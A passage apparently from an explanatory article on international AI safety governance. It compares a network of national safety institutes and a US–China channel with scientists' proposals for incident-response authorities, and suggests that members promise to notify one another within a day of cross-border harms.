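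The institute network is closest in form to the scientists' proposal, since its members are mostly the kind of national body they had in mind. It differs most in purpose, because the signatories wanted authorities that could respond to incidents in their own countries, and many of the institutes can only test models and give advice. The US–China channel is closest in purpose, but it connects two governments and, as far as is publicly known, no safety authorities.

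Closing some of the gaps would be easier than building a new organisation. The members of the network could promise to tell one another within a day when a model from one country harms people or computers in another. That would need no treaty, and it would give Australia a right to hear from the American institute about any such harm the company had reported to it. China could make the same promise to its neighbours or through the channel with Washington. But the American institute could not honestly promise much, because it relies on developers to report accidents voluntarily.
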